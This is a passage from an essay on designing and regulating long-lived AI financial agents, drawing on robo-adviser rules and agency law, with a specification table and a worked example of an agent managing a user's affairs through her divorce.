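The four regulators thus agree that a regulated firm is responsible for an agent it deploys itself. If Denise's robo-adviser gave her an agent, the firm would be responsible for it in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Nobody has yet said which company would have to notice that she had divorced if she connected an outside agent to her US brokerage account.

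### A specification for a long-lived agent

The lessons from robo-adviser regulation that still apply despite these objections are fairly concrete. A deployer could build them into any agent that acts for months without approval for each step, and an examiner could check for them.

| Part | What the agent does | What an examiner checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dated profile | Stores each fact with its source and the date the user last confirmed it | Whether old facts carry new dates |
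| Updating triggers | Asks about costly instructions once a year, and about affected ones within days of a major event | Days between the event and the question |
| Silence | Keeps up essential payments, pauses optional spending, and asks only the most important question | What continued and what stopped |
| Reversals | Acts on new facts promptly, and delays drastic orders only as the user agreed beforehand | Whether each delay matches her instruction |
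| Limits | Caps single payments and monthly totals, and asks before irreversible acts | Any action above a limit |
| Successor contact | Keeps the name of someone to alert or to take over, and confirms it yearly | Date of the last confirmation |
| Conflict record | Lists every payment or business interest that could influence a choice | Whether choices change with the payments |

Agency law already has something like an updating trigger. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority can end when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Kolt cites this rule when discussing how agency relationships end. For an AI agent, it would make sense to apply the rule to each instruction separately, because a lost job or a divorce undermines only some of the principal's instructions. The Restatement also requires an agent to tell the principal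 facts it knows she would want to know, so an agent that has read a redundancy letter should not wait for the yearly check.

The limits also have to cover any helper agents that an AI agent starts to do part of a job. Otherwise, ten helpers could each spend $500 under a $500 cap. A human agent can normally appoint subagents only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach her. An AI agent could follow the same rule, with all its helpers sharing one cap and one log.

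### Denise's divorce, step by step

Denise is 52, and her agent has followed this specification for some years. Her husband uses an agent from the same provider, and both agents can read a family calendar. Her robo-adviser account holds $160,000, with 60% in stocks. The couple also have $48,000 in joint savings.

On March 3, a family lawyer's office emails Denise to confirm an appointment. She may be planning a divorce, or she may be helping a friend. The agent marks "married, confirmed last June" as uncertain and changes nothing else. It asks her privately whether any of her instructions need to change. It also keeps the appointment off the family calendar, where her husband would see it before she told him about it.

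On March 5, Denise replies that they are separating. The agent records this with the date and looks for every instruction that depends on the marriage.

| Instruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Pay the mortgage and utilities | Continues, because missed payments would hurt both of them |
| Put $600 a month into joint savings for holidays | Pauses and asks, since she can restart it later |
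| Let her husband's agent see her spending | Suspends access and tells her |
| Call her husband in an emergency | Asks for someone else that day, and she names her sister |
| Rely on his employer's health insurance | Warns her that the divorce may end her coverage |
| Keep 60% of her investments in stocks | Asks what money she will need soon, and leaves questions about risk for later |

At 1:10 a.m. on March 9, after an argument, Denise tells the agent to move all $48,000 of the joint savings into her own account and cancel her husband's car insurance. The transfer is above her limit, and she once told the agent to hold drastic orders overnight, so the agent says it will wait until 8 a.m. It also warns her that both orders could get her into legal trouble. In California, for example, once a divorce case has begun, neither spouse may cancel the other's insurance. Neither may move property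 without the other's written consent or a court order, except for ordinary and necessary spending. In the morning Denise withdraws both orders. If she had still wanted to move $24,000, half the savings, and her lawyer had approved, the agent should have moved it.

In April and May, Denise stops answering for five weeks. The agent keeps paying the mortgage and leaves the holiday savings paused. It sends her one message a week, always about health insurance, because a mistake there would cost her the most. After the third message, it tells her sister that Denise hasn't been replying. It doesn't mention the divorce, because Denise never said it could.

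The court grants the divorce in September. Under federal law, Denise can usually stay on her former husband's employer plan for up to 36 months at her own expense, but someone has to notify the plan within 60 days. The agent prepares the notice that afternoon and asks her to approve it.

Half of Denise's investments go to her former husband, which leaves her $80,000. The robo-adviser's records show only a large withdrawal. With Denise's permission, the agent tells the robo-adviser that she has divorced and will need $30,000 within a year for legal bills and a deposit on a flat. If the firm keeps that $30,000 in cash and puts 60% of the remaining $50,000 in stocks, she will have $30,000 in stocks. Without the message, the firm would have kept 60% of the full $80,000, or $48,000, in stocks, and if the market had halved, she would have lost $24,000 instead of $15,000.

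Denise also says she never wants to see another loss. The agent records this with the date and plans to ask again in three months, because she has just had a very hard year. If she gives the same answer in December, the agent will pass it on to the robo-adviser.

In October, the agent looks for new car insurance. One insurer pays the agent's provider $150 for each new customer, so the agent shows Denise that payment next to the quotes.

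A harder conflict arises when Denise and her former husband use agents from the same provider to agree on a price for her share of the family car. Kolt raises a similar case, in which one company's agents act for both buyer and seller. Suppose Denise would accept $6,000 and he would pay up to $9,000. If the provider's system can see both figures, the price it chooses could shift as much as $3,000 from one of them to the other, even though the provider earns nothing either way. The provider should keep the two agents' information separate and tell each user that it also serves the other. If it can't separate the information, it should decline the job.

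The specification would not prevent every harm. Suppose that before the settlement, Denise had told the agent to move $20,000 to a friend's account so that the court wouldn't count it. If she had raised her limits beforehand and confirmed the order after a week's wait, all seven parts of the specification would have allowed it. The agent should still refuse, because agency law only requires an agent to follow lawful instructions, and hiding assets from a divorce court is unlawful. But she might also ask it to book the children's summer so that their father hardly sees them, which could be legal if no custody order exists yet. Robo-adviser regulators never had to deal with anything like this, and Kolt's principle of inclusivity doesn't settle how much weight the agent should give to the father or the children.
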